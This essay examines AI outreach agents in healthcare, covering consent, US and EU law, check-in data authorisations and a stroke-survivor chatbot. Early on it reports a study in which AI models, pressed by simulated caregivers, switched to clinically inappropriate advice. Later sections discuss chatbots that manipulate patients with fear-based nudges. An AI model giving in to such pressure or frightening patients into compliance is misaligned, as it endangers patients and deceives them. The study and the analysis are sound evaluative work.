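An agent can also fail a patient through sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied this in simulated conversations with caregivers. They used clinical guidelines and reference works to write 450 cases about older adults, children and animals, and instructed AI models to advise as a physician or vet. In some conversations, the caregiver only asked what to do. In others, the caregiver kept asking for a clinically worse option over as many as five messages.

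All but one of the models gave appropriate first advice in at least 88% of cases when the caregiver expressed no preference. Many changed their advice when the caregiver pressed for the worse option. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to inappropriate care in 33.9% of the cases it had initially answered well, compared with 3.9% when the caregiver asked neutral follow-up questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 70.2% and 19.3%. In one case, the model offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medication for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating the clinical objections to it.

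These rates do not measure how often real patients would get bad advice, because the simulated caregivers were unusually persistent and another AI model judged the answers. Two medical trainees who checked a sample also found more switching under pressure, but by 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 in the AI model's ratings. The problem is probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

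Mishra and colleagues also compared older patients who asked for the worse option themselves with adult children who asked on their behalf. The models gave in to both groups about equally often. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models seldom asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where they first gave inappropriate advice, and in 17.5% of final replies where the advice had stayed appropriate.

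An outreach agent that is quick to agree does not necessarily respect a patient's autonomy. Suppose a man's daughter answers the phone and says he is too tired for his scan. If the agent cancels it, it has followed a preference that may be hers alone. If he comes to the phone and asks whether he can safely wait until summer, a reassuring yes could leave him with a false belief about his own risk. The agent should pass the question to a clinician so that he gets advice before he decides, and then accept his decision even if he goes against the recommendation.

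The danger is greatest on lines like Duke's, where patients call about symptoms. Many will say they have only a slight temperature and do not want to bother the nurse. An agent that takes them at their word may miss the infection that Yesil worries about. Fixed rules can help, such as one that sends every chemotherapy patient with a fever to a nurse, whatever the patient says about it. Instructions to the model seem to help less. In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put the patient's care first. Switching under pressure fell by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 32.4%, and by about 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5, to 42.1%.

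### Patients' own agents

Patients are starting to use software of their own. Caregivers already rely on general-purpose chatbots for referrals, scheduling and forms, according to *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026). Agents that book appointments directly are the next step. Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, says health systems will have to choose between blocking these agents and building their own (Bruce, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, 2026).

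A patient's own agent could undo several of the steps in the mammogram call. It can refuse without feeling rude, and can turn down the tenth call as easily as the first. It can ask who ordered the test, compare every free slot instead of taking the one offered, and let the patient consider the choice in her own time. That gives her some of the freedom from the provider's control that the right to hang up gives mainly to people who are comfortable using it.

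She gets much less of that freedom if the provider blocks outside agents and offers its own, since the provider would then set the aims of both sides of the conversation. The maker of an independent agent may also have interests that differ from hers. The agent may also be as sycophantic as the models in the caregiver study. If she tells it that she is probably fine without a mammogram, it might agree and decline the clinic's call, and she would never hear why the clinic called. The patients whom WellSpan called, who had no active online account, are among the least likely to have such an agent, so the least protected people would get the most calls.

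The two agents could also settle on an appointment without her. She would then be like the New Jersey patients who never opened their letters, except that her own software would have accepted the slot. A provider can reduce this risk by asking the patient herself to confirm. Her agent should also check that she still wants it to refuse calls. If she tells it in January to decline all screening calls, it may still be declining them in June, after a friend's diagnosis has changed her mind.

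## What patients can agree to after the provider has adopted a system

Before an AI agent can phone a patient about a mammogram, the provider needs her number and, under US law, her consent to the call. The provider often has both before it buys the agent, because she wrote her number on a registration form, signed a general consent at the front desk and perhaps ticked a box agreeing to texts. Those answers stay in her record, where any system the provider adopts later can use them.

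Permission collected this way can be bundled consent, which covers too much at once. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, describe "front-door consent", in which a clinic's forms cover billing, data security and much else, and a patient must accept them all or go without care there. Permission can also be inherited consent, which outlasts its original purpose, as when a provider applies an old contact preference to a new system.

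Some patients sign without having seen the document. Paula Stannard, who directs the federal office that enforces health privacy law, wrote on a form at her own eye doctor's office that she had not received the privacy notice it asked her to acknowledge, according to The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026). Many of the patients interviewed by the reporter, Alex Rosenblat, were afraid that if they objected in this way, staff might see them as difficult and make it harder for them to get care.

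### Inherited consent for prescription texts

Magnolia Regional Health Center, a rural hospital in Mississippi, texts patients five minutes after a clinician sends an electronic prescription. *Interaction with SMS text-reminders correlate with improved medication adherence and readmission rates* (Long, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,276 of the hospital's heart failure patients, whose median age was 76. The hospital "inherited" their consent to prescription texts from the contact preferences it had already recorded, and did not ask them separately.

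The text message names the prescriber and contains a personal link. After entering her date of birth, the patient can see where her prescription has gone and read about the drug. She sometimes also finds a coupon or a card that lowers her co-payment, the share of the price she pays herself. She can schedule a reminder to collect the drug, and the hospital seeks her consent to that reminder through the software. For the original text message, which she had not requested, the hospital relied on an old record instead of asking her.

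A patient who accepts texts from her hospital would probably expect one about a new prescription, but it is much less clear that she agreed to see coupons. A coupon is an incentive rather than a nudge because it changes what she pays, and it also benefits the company that sells the drug. It could still be the most useful thing on the page. Patients did not fill 49.1% of prescriptions for Entresto, an expensive heart drug, compared with 38.9% for beta-blockers, which are cheap. But about 79% of the patients had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people, and federal law generally bars them from using manufacturers' coupons with it. For them, the coupon was little more than an advertisement unless the page also offered a discount that works without insurance.

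Patients could easily opt out of the texts by replying or through the linked page, and a doctor could opt a patient out for a particular visit. Of the 857 patients who got texts, 66 (7.7%) opted out and 791 clicked on a link at least once. Clicks are better evidence than silence that patients found the texts useful, but they do not show that patients wanted the coupons. The study describes no way for patients to keep the reminders but decline the rest.

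It is also unclear how much the texts changed what patients did. Patients filled about 61% of the prescriptions for which they had clicked a link and 57% of the others. As with the patients who replied to texts in Colorado, people who click a link may already intend to collect their pills. Long and colleagues, who include employees of the health software company DrFirst, acknowledge this and call for a randomised trial.

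### Drug advertising at check-in

Phreesia sells software that patients use to fill in forms and pay before an appointment. According to Phreesia's *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to investors, the company handled about 180 million visits in its last financial year, roughly one in six outpatient visits in the US. Clinics pay a subscription, while drug companies and other organisations pay to show messages to patients, mostly under contracts priced by engagement.

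Phreesia needs a patient's signed authorisation to tailor these messages to her illness. The federal privacy law HIPAA lets patients use this form to release health data for purposes beyond their care. Benefit Revolution's *How Doctor Offices Harvest Your Personal Health Information and Circumvent HIPAA Protection* (2022) reproduces a version that Washington Post readers asked the columnist Geoffrey Fowler about that year. It let the patient's provider release what she had typed at check-in so that Phreesia could choose "health-related materials" for her, which might include advertisements for treatments. A version quoted in a forum post, *Caution when doing online check in for physician appointments (Phreesia)*, also covered her medical, insurance and appointment records.

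Phreesia explains in *Improving outcomes, protecting patient privacy* that the form is optional and appears after the patient checks in. If she declines, the session ends and she sees her doctor as planned. This is better in one respect than what the Mississippi hospital did, because Phreesia asks about a specific use of her data and she can refuse it immediately.

Many patients may still not notice that this form differs from the earlier ones, because they have just used the same screen to complete several forms that the clinic needs. Under Phreesia's *Platform Privacy Policy*, the company may even present the authorisation while patients are filling in intake forms. The phrase "health-related materials" also makes the purpose easy to miss. Patients would understand the choice better if the form asked, "May we use your medical records to show you advertisements that drug companies pay for?"

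Revoking the authorisation takes a patient more effort than giving it. She can revoke it while using Phreesia's platform, but after the visit she has to write to the company with her name, date of birth, home address and provider's name. The American Medical Association warns in *Watch out for retail health clinics’ privacy and consent practices* that data released under an authorisation may lose HIPAA's protection. Phreesia says it does not sell patients' data, does not collect abortion history or psychotherapy notes from providers under the authorisation, and asks for a second consent before passing a patient's details to a sponsor.

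Phreesia reports that 87% of patients were likely to discuss managing high blood pressure with their doctor after seeing a message about it. That figure measures intentions, and many of those patients might have raised the subject anyway. The company also reports that people with a history of smoking were 234% more likely to get screened for lung cancer after a campaign, but does not say what the comparison was.

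In October 2025, Rosenblat encountered a form that was harder to refuse while using Phreesia's software to check in for an online appointment at a women's clinic in Virginia. By signing the clinic's privacy notice, patients agreed to share their records through a health information exchange (HIE), a network that other providers can search. The notice listed "Say No Thanks" as a choice, but the only button was "I accept", and the software would not continue until it was clicked. Rosenblat emailed the address in the notice, and the next day an employee of Privia, which manages the clinic's services, promised to opt the reporter out before the appointment. Rosenblat then clicked "I accept" and typed "I opt out of HIE" in the name box.

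Lior Strahilevitz, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, calls this a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. Lucia Savage, a former federal health privacy official, thinks carelessness is a more likely cause, because providers often just paste paper forms onto a web page. It is also hard to tell who is responsible. Phreesia told The Markup that the provider determines a form's content and interface options, but none of the companies involved answered detailed questions about how much control clinics have. A small clinic usually buys whatever is affordable and ready to use, so its patients may be unable to refuse something that nobody at the clinic deliberately made compulsory.

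### What US law makes providers ask and tell

The same message can fall under several laws. *Dark Patterns in Healthcare* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Clark Hill, advises providers to identify the kind of legal act they are asking for and then design the choice to match. These are the main requirements for the systems discussed here.

| Situation | What the provider must ask for | What the provider must tell the patient |
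|---|---|---|
| Call about care in an AI or recorded voice | Prior consent, which she usually gives with her phone number | Who is calling, and a number to call back |
| Marketing call in such a voice | Signed written consent | That she is agreeing to automated marketing and need not agree in order to buy anything |
| Refill reminder for a current prescription | No HIPAA authorisation, if any payment from the drug's maker only covers the cost of sending it | Nothing specific |
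| Release of health data for paid advertising | Signed authorisation, which generally cannot be a condition of treatment | Which data will go to whom, why, and how to revoke |
| HIPAA privacy notice | Acknowledgement that she received it | How the provider may use and share her data |
| AI-generated message about a patient's health, California | Nothing | That AI generated it and how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician reviewed it |
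| AI used in a health service or treatment, Texas | Nothing | That AI is involved, by the day of the service except in an emergency |

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets the rules on calls. AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the act, as Compliance Hub notes, so an agent like WellSpan's needs consent before it phones anyone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has treated a patient who gives a provider her number as consenting to healthcare calls within the scope of that consent. This is less settled since a 2025 Supreme Court decision let federal trial courts depart from the FCC's interpretations. The consent requirements for texts are often looser because the act covers texts from an "autodialer", a term the Supreme Court defined narrowly in 2021. Software that texts patients from a stored list usually falls outside that definition.

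The FCC adopted a rule to stop companies from using one signature as consent to marketing from hundreds of "partners" named behind a link. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025, and the FCC has since removed it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC's Final Rule on Consent Kills One-to-One Consent Requirement* (2025).

A patient who consented can withdraw in any reasonable way, including by texting STOP. Under a rule that the FCC has postponed until 31 January 2027, one STOP would end all automated calls and texts from that caller that require consent. A draft for the commission's September 2026 meeting, FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would instead let callers apply a STOP only to the type of informational message the patient was answering. That would suit someone who is tired of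 flu-shot texts but relies on appointment reminders. However, a patient who wants no messages at all might have to refuse each type separately, so a consumer group supported the change only if callers also offer a way to stop everything. The draft would also let callers name a single accepted method of opting out, so telling the receptionist to stop the texts might not count.

HIPAA exempts refill reminders from its marketing rules because they support treatment the patient already receives, but the exemption depends on who pays for them and how much. If a drug company paid the Mississippi hospital more than the cost of sending a reminder, the hospital would need each patient's signed authorisation, and an inherited preference for texts would not be enough. A patient would be unlikely to know about a payment within that limit, since the hospital does not have to tell her about it.

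Under HIPAA, a provider has to ask patients to acknowledge its privacy notice, but if a patient does not sign, it can record why. The US health department confirmed to The Markup that HIPAA neither requires patients to agree to the notice nor forbids providers from insisting that they do. The department plans to abolish the acknowledgement, which would remove a pointless signature but would not make it easier for patients to refuse data sharing. Stacey Tovino, a professor of health privacy law, suggests requiring notices that mention an opt-out to link to it in the next sentence.

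California's law on AI messages, which took effect in January 2025, does not cover administrative matters such as scheduling. An agent that only books a mammogram need not disclose under this law that it is an AI, although much of the steering happens in booking calls. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that a licensed clinician is speaking, which could apply to an agent marketed as a nurse. The Texas law took effect the same month and has no exemption for messages that a clinician has reviewed. But a provider may be able to comply by including a line in its registration papers, so a patient could be told about the agent months before it contacts them.

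### When there is only one clinic

None of these laws gives a patient a say in whether her provider adopts a system. She can at most agree or refuse to have it used on her, and her agreement is meaningful only if she could have refused, knew that she could, and would not have lost much by refusing.

Suppose a woman lives in a county with one clinic, an hour's drive from the next. The clinic now uses an AI agent to answer its phones, book visits and take refill requests. The agent also brings up any screening a caller is overdue for. Her registration papers include one line saying that the clinic "uses automated tools to communicate with patients", and she signs at the bottom.

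If callers can reach the clinic only through the agent, she cannot refuse it without giving up her care. If callers can ask for a receptionist but nobody tells them, she can refuse in theory, but the few callers who do will mostly be people used to arguing with phone systems. If the receptionist answers only on two mornings a week, she may have to wait several days for a refill if she refuses the agent. Strahilevitz points out that courts dealing with other kinds of privacy have declined to recognise an opt-out that is possible but unduly onerous. By that standard, her signature would show at most that the clinic had notified her.

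Patients can also face this kind of pressure outside remote clinics. In MIT Technology Review's *Need medical help?* (2018), the privacy researcher Mary Madden describes arriving late and in pain for a surgeon's appointment she had waited months to get. The front desk asked her to enter her medical history on an unfamiliar tablet. She saw no clear way to decline and still get care, so she filled it in. The city presumably had other surgeons, but refusing at that point would have meant waiting months again.

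The woman with one clinic would have to accept its software, but she could still refuse prompts meant to change her mind. Although the clinic may be unable to run a second phone system for her, it can easily mark her record so that the agent takes her refill request without mentioning screening. It can also exclude her data from any use that her care does not require.

### Whether adoption needs each patient's consent

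Spector-Bagdady and London would agree that she has no claim to veto the phone system. A clinic does not ask each patient how to buy equipment or sterilise an operating room, because these decisions affect everyone and the clinic has to balance many people's interests. They put an AI warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the same category. But they think consent may suit a choice that depends on a patient's own preferences, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapist.

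Some patients and professionals share this view. In a focus group for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared a doctor's AI to a plumber's tools, which customers do not ask about. A bioinformatician in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture.

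Patients do not consent to a provider's choice of sutures or receptionists, and adopting an automated agent is a similar institutional choice. The comparison with sutures works well for an agent that finds a free appointment. It works less well for one that keeps offering a mammogram to a woman who has said no, because the choice of suture has no influence on whether she has the operation. A clinic that told its receptionists to press every hesitant caller would also owe patients an explanation, because patients are owed one for the pressure, whether a person or a machine applies it.

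On another view, a provider must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told. However, legal scholar Sara Gerke explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that informed consent doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, though there are exceptions.

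The surveys cover AI in general, and a patient's reasons for wanting to know could be good or bad. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* suggests judging an objection by the interest behind it. A patient who does not want her records sent to an outside company, or who belongs to a group the model has not been tested on, has a stronger claim than one who just dislikes the technology. For outreach, the most relevant fact is often the system's aim. A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram might discount the agent's reassurance if she knew its maker earned money only when she booked.

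Disclosure may protect the provider more than the patient. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent cannot make an inadequate tool acceptable, because patients cannot assess or fix its defects. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and rejects a general duty to disclose. If a tool performs worse for some ethnic groups, the hospital should correct it, restrict it or stop using it. Telling patients about the flaw while continuing to use the tool shifts responsibility for the flaw to them. Hatherley also rejects the argument that patients may refuse AI because they have rational worries about its effects on society. Patients have such worries about managed care too, and nobody thinks this entitles them to refuse it.

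Hatherley's argument is weaker for automated outreach than for diagnosis. It covers only tools that advise clinicians and do not change after approval, which excludes AI phone agents and software that learns from each patient's responses. A doctor can weigh a diagnostic tool's advice before it affects the patient, whereas an outreach agent is designed to influence the patient directly. Knowing what the agent is meant to achieve helps the patient resist that influence.

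The warning about responsibility still applies. In the suicide-prevention trial, patients offered the skills course read about its possible risks and could decline, but it may have harmed some who accepted. A better consent form would not have prevented any such harm. Similarly, a clinic with a faulty symptom line has to repair it regardless of what its patients have signed.

These arguments suggest that a provider does not need each patient's consent to adopt a system if it has good evidence that the system is safe and works. It should tell patients when they are communicating with software and what the software is designed to get them to do. It needs their agreement before it uses their data for someone else's purposes, and it should let them refuse persuasion without losing access to care.

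### When to ask, tell or do neither

Mello, Char and Xu propose that providers sort AI tools by first estimating the risk of physical harm, including the chance that an error will reach the patient before anyone catches it. The provider then considers whether the patient could do anything useful with information about the tool, such as opting out or checking its work. Stanford Law School's critical commentary *Consent All the Way Down* summarises the resulting rule, which the examples below apply to systems from this and earlier sections.

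| Risk of physical harm | Can the patient act on the information? | What the provider should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Ask for consent | AI agent assessing symptoms, where callers can choose a nurse |
| High | No | Notify | Sepsis warning that runs for every inpatient |
| Low | Yes | Notify | AI agent booking mammograms, where callers can ask for a person |
| Low | No | Neither | Software that picks the hour for a routine reminder |

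Mello's slide presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists what to disclose to patients: that the provider uses a tool, what it does, roughly how it works, what the clinician's role is, why the provider believes it improves care, how the provider monitors it, and any choice the patient has. For outreach, a provider should add what the tool is designed to get the patient to do and who profits if it succeeds.

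The framework addresses tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in healthcare, according to the researchers quoted by Stanford Health Policy (2025). That is changing. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors checking its work only at first. Clinicians also don't review each sentence a phone agent speaks, so applying the framework to the two agents in the table extends it beyond its intended scope. Kusterbeck describes other criteria, which call for consent in advance whenever a tool makes decisions on its own. Applied strictly, these would require consent even for an agent that only picks an appointment time, so the level of risk still has to be considered.

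According to the commentary, people who oversee a tool may not reliably catch its errors, because they tend to defer to machines, and patients may be unable to do the checking expected of them under the framework. Mello, Char and Xu suggest that a daughter who knows AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might log in and look for mistakes, but they also warn that hospital patients have too much information to absorb. Many providers may also be unable to judge the risks. In a 2025 survey, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. An organisation that cannot assess a tool may put it in the category that requires no action.

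Two features of the framework make it a poor guide to nudging. It measures risk by physical harm, so an agent that keeps pressing a reluctant woman until she books a safe procedure counts as low-risk. It also makes the duty to disclose depend partly on whether the patient can opt out, which the provider often decides. If the clinic in the one-clinic county removed its receptionist, callers could do less with the information, so the clinic would have to disclose less. A provider should instead assess the tool as if patients had every choice the provider could reasonably offer.

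Disclosure can also have drawbacks. Mello, Char and Xu cite evidence that patients find AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own but rate them lower once they learn that AI wrote them. Mello and her colleagues accept that some patients might turn down a helpful service for this reason, but argue that findings about messages do not justify withholding disclosure for every other tool.

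### Substitutes for individual consent

The option to deal with a person matters most to patients who cannot go to another provider. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that patients be able to refuse AI where a reasonable alternative exists, without facing delays or worse care. This may take less staff time than providers fear. If 8% of callers asked for a person, about the share who opted out of the Mississippi texts, a clinic with 200 calls a day would have 16 for staff to answer. At four minutes each, the average at UC San Diego before automation, those calls would take just over an hour. The share could be much higher for phone calls than for texts, but the clinic would then learn that many of its patients do not want the agent.

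Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. They argue that patients should always be able to ask for a human check. But where the nearest radiologist is days away, the disease could spread while a patient waits for that check. Sending a sample of the images and every disputed result to a distant radiologist would be more realistic.

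An easy opt-out is cheaper, and it works better for messages than for phone lines. Opting out should take no more effort than agreeing did, and patients should be able to refuse one use at a time. The Mississippi patients could then have kept their reminders without the coupons. An opt-out does little for people who never learn of it, as the unreturned forms in Colorado suggest. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes telling patients about AI in one sentence, followed by a 30-second summary and a longer explanation for anyone who wants it. The clinician would then ask the patient to explain in her own words what the AI adds, and offer a human-only route without penalty. An outreach agent could use the first step by saying at the start of a call, "I'm an automated assistant, and you can ask for a person or tell us to stop calling."

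Neither measure lets patients influence the design of the system or the decision to buy it. A patient panel could influence both if the provider consulted it before signing the contract. Its members could try the mammogram call and object to the question about mornings or afternoons, which would remain even if individual patients opted out. Like the community members whom Largent and colleagues would consult about research, panel members could not consent for anyone else. A panel chosen by the provider may also lack people who avoid the clinic or have little spare time. The provider should therefore publish the panel's objections and its replies, so that other patients can see which objections it overruled.

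A public register would list the automated systems that a provider uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki have run such registers for city services since 2020. An entry for an outreach system could give its purpose, the data it uses, the vendor, any payment tied to patients' choices and how to refuse. Few patients would read the register before a call, so it would be a weak way to notify them. It would be more useful to journalists, regulators and patients' organisations, who could compare providers, for example on whether their agents call back after a patient refuses.

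The Stanford Law School commentary goes further than all of these by proposing that intermediaries with the skill to act on patients' behalf should evaluate AI. According to the commentary, such bodies do not yet exist in healthcare and would be very hard to build. A modest start would be a patients' organisation with access to a register and the right to test a provider's phone agent. Its testers could call the agent posing as hesitant patients, and the organisation could publish how many times they had to refuse.

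## A chatbot for stroke survivors, examined under European law

In the European Union, regulators already do some of the checking that such intermediaries would do. Software with a medical purpose must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of patients' data, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation.

*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) applies all three laws to a chatbot that a hospital gives stroke patients at discharge. At home, the chatbot answers their health questions, nudges them to follow medical advice and collects questionnaires about their recovery for the hospital. It could help people who often feel abandoned after discharge. But more than half of stroke survivors have lasting physical or cognitive problems, and some of them may find it hard to see through or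 resist a persuasive message.

### How the researchers compared designs

Two specialists in human–computer interaction drew on earlier work on a chatbot for stroke patients in the Czech Republic to list ten questions a designer has to answer, such as whether the chatbot only answers patients or also offers advice unasked. They set out several options for each question and judged how each option would affect the chatbot's legal position, looking at its intended purpose, its medical authority and the data it uses.

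Four legal scholars checked the analysis independently and sent written comments. The group discussed its disagreements and went through this process three times, until everyone agreed. In the last round, a stroke clinician checked that the conclusions made clinical sense.

A patient might ask the chatbot to confirm that she should take her anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, in the morning. The chatbot could reply that her medical record lists noon, or it could tell her that she is wrong and should take it at noon. Both answers use the same data, but the second corrects her treatment, so it is more likely to make the chatbot a medical device.

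No patient used the chatbot in this study and no regulator ruled on it, so the conclusions are informed predictions. Marsfeldt and colleagues accept that another assessor might interpret the rules differently and that they have not covered every design. They warn against using the paper as a blueprint for compliance. The comparison is still useful because many of its examples change one feature at a time, whereas a ruling on a finished product might not show which feature mattered.

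### Small changes that make a chatbot a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A wooden stick in an ice lolly is a food accessory, but an identical stick is a medical device if its maker sells it for holding down patients' tongues. A chatbot can tell the general public that a daily walk improves well-being without becoming a medical device, but regulators may regard the same advice as treatment if the chatbot gives it to stroke survivors to help them regain movement.

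A higher risk class is expensive for the maker. It can certify its own device in Class I, the lowest-risk class, but from Class IIa upwards it must produce clinical evidence, and an outside body reviews the device. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, and one risky function raises the class of the whole chatbot.

Marsfeldt and colleagues rate six kinds of advice that a chatbot might offer without being asked.

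| What prompts the advice | Example (paraphrased) | Likelihood that the chatbot is a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since everyone gets the same tip | Physical activity is good for well-being | Low |
| A date or season | Respiratory infections increase in winter | Moderate |
| A topic the patient mentions | Pack medication in separate bags when you travel | Low to moderate |
| The patient's answers to follow-up questions | Take a copy of your prescription abroad | Low to moderate |
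| The patient's known condition | You have high blood pressure, so remember your anticoagulants | High |
| A prediction from behaviour or health data | You may be running low, so consider a refill | High |

These ratings are for a chatbot that is not part of a patient's medical care. If a hospital gives patients the chatbot at discharge, it is probably a medical device, even if it offers only generic tips.

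The likelihood does not rise at every step. A seasonal message gets a moderate rating because its timing may match a milestone in someone's treatment. The likelihood clearly jumps when the chatbot applies medical knowledge to one patient's condition, because an error can then affect her treatment and she may be unable to spot it. The researchers' example illustrates the danger. Anticoagulants do not treat high blood pressure, and uncontrolled high blood pressure makes bleeding on them more likely. A patient who cannot tell anticoagulants from blood pressure drugs would see nothing wrong with the message.

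To predict a refill, the chatbot has to infer a need the patient has not mentioned, and nobody checks whether it is right, even though her doctor may have stopped the drug last week. But the high rating seems too strict for the simplest version, which only counts the days since the pharmacy dispensed a 30-day supply. This version does little more than a phone alarm, which Marsfeldt and colleagues note can help people take their medication without being a medical device.

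The scale measures medical purpose, not pressure on the patient. A refill message that a patient requested may suit her better than an unwanted daily tip, but it is more likely to need outside review. A developer who wants to avoid that review has a reason to keep the advice generic.

Safety features can also change a chatbot's legal status. Some recovery questionnaires ask about thoughts of self-harm. Responding to such thoughts with a helpline number does not normally make the chatbot a medical device, but automatically alerting a clinician probably makes it a Class IIb device. An alert might save a patient who cannot bring herself to call, but it also takes away her choice about seeking help, and patients who know about it may hide their thoughts. As one solution, the researchers suggest asking for her consent before alerting anyone, which preserves her choice without requiring her to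 make the call.

### A true message that is also frightening

The last of the ten design questions is when encouragement becomes manipulation. Marsfeldt and colleagues propose that nudges should respect autonomy, explain their purpose, be truthful, reflect real benefits and risks, account for vulnerability and fit the patient's goals. They illustrate each principle with a nudge and a manipulative counterpart.

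The example for autonomy contrasts a nudge, "It's time for your hand exercises, would you like to start now or later?", with a manipulative version, "Start your hand exercises now or your recovery will fail." The manipulative version is worse because it makes a false threat. But the nudge, like the mammogram agent's question about mornings or afternoons, doesn't give the patient a way to say no. Adding "or skip today" would fix this.

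The pair of messages on benefits and risks is clearer. "Taking your medication supports your recovery" is a fair claim, while "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke" is false. In the pair on truthfulness, the manipulative message is "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise." The researchers object to invented figures, so if the figure were real, this message would resemble the London text about nine in ten people attending.

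These principles are harder to apply to a message that is both true and frightening. If a woman starts skipping her anticoagulant, the chatbot could tell her, "Missing doses raises your risk of another stroke. If the tablets are bothering you, the stroke nurse can help." Or it could say, "Another stroke could leave you unable to speak to your grandchildren."

Both messages are true, and both may frighten her. The principle of truthfulness allows them, but the principle on vulnerability forbids exploiting fear. The first message is frightening only because the risk is frightening, and it tells her what she can do. The second names the outcome she probably dreads most and leaves out how likely it is. If the software chose that message because mentioning her grandchildren had worked before, it is using her fear to get her to comply.

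Frightening her is most dangerous if she has a good reason to skip doses. Suppose she stopped because her nose kept bleeding. A frightening message could make her take the tablets again before she has told anyone, and more serious bleeding could follow. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask why she missed the doses and pass any mention of bleeding to a clinician. Asking would also show more respect for her decision, because it allows that she may have had a reason. But a chatbot that did this would almost certainly be a medical device.

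### What each ban requires

The paper's heading for these pairs describes the manipulative messages as "leading to exclusion under the AI Act". This is too strong for most of them, since manipulation alone does not make a system illegal. Article 5 of the Act contains two relevant bans, and each applies only when all its elements are present.

| Element | Ban on manipulative techniques | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities |
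|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
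| Harm | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | The same |

The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret these elements. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and authorities must assess each case individually.

The first ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques because they improve its results, so the ban could apply to adaptive nudging that its designers thought harmless. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions. The European Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored to a person's data, if they influence the person to the point of significant harm. A technique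 can still be manipulative if the person notices it but cannot control or resist its effect.

The ban applies only to substantial distortion and does not cover lawful persuasion, but a true message can still fall under it. The European Commission draws on consumer law, and the EU's highest court has held under that law that accurate information can mislead people, depending on how it is presented. The message about the grandchildren could therefore distort a decision even though it is true.

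Harm is the hardest element for most health nudges to meet. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the person is. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the ban applies even if the developer didn't intend that harm. Losing control over a decision does not seem to count as significant harm by itself. The European Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

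Whether the first ban applies depends largely on harm, as the case of the woman with the nosebleeds shows. If the chatbot had learned to frighten patients into taking their tablets, and its developer had done nothing about the foreseeable risk of bleeding, all the elements of the ban might be present. If she had instead grown careless about her tablets, and the same message led her to take them safely, the ban probably would not apply, however unpleasant the message. Another of the paper's manipulative examples, "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family", would also probably be legal if the chatbot sent it once, but sending it every day to someone with depression could do serious psychological harm.

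According to the online guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, the second ban requires a named vulnerability, material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique. Memory loss after a stroke could count as a disability, so a chatbot that kept trying to sell expensive services to a patient who forgot her earlier refusals might break this ban. Fear of another stroke is not a named vulnerability, although many patients who have that fear are also old or disabled.

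### Medical treatment and explicit consent

Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the bans should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, "such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation". These practices must be lawful and meet medical standards, for example by having explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

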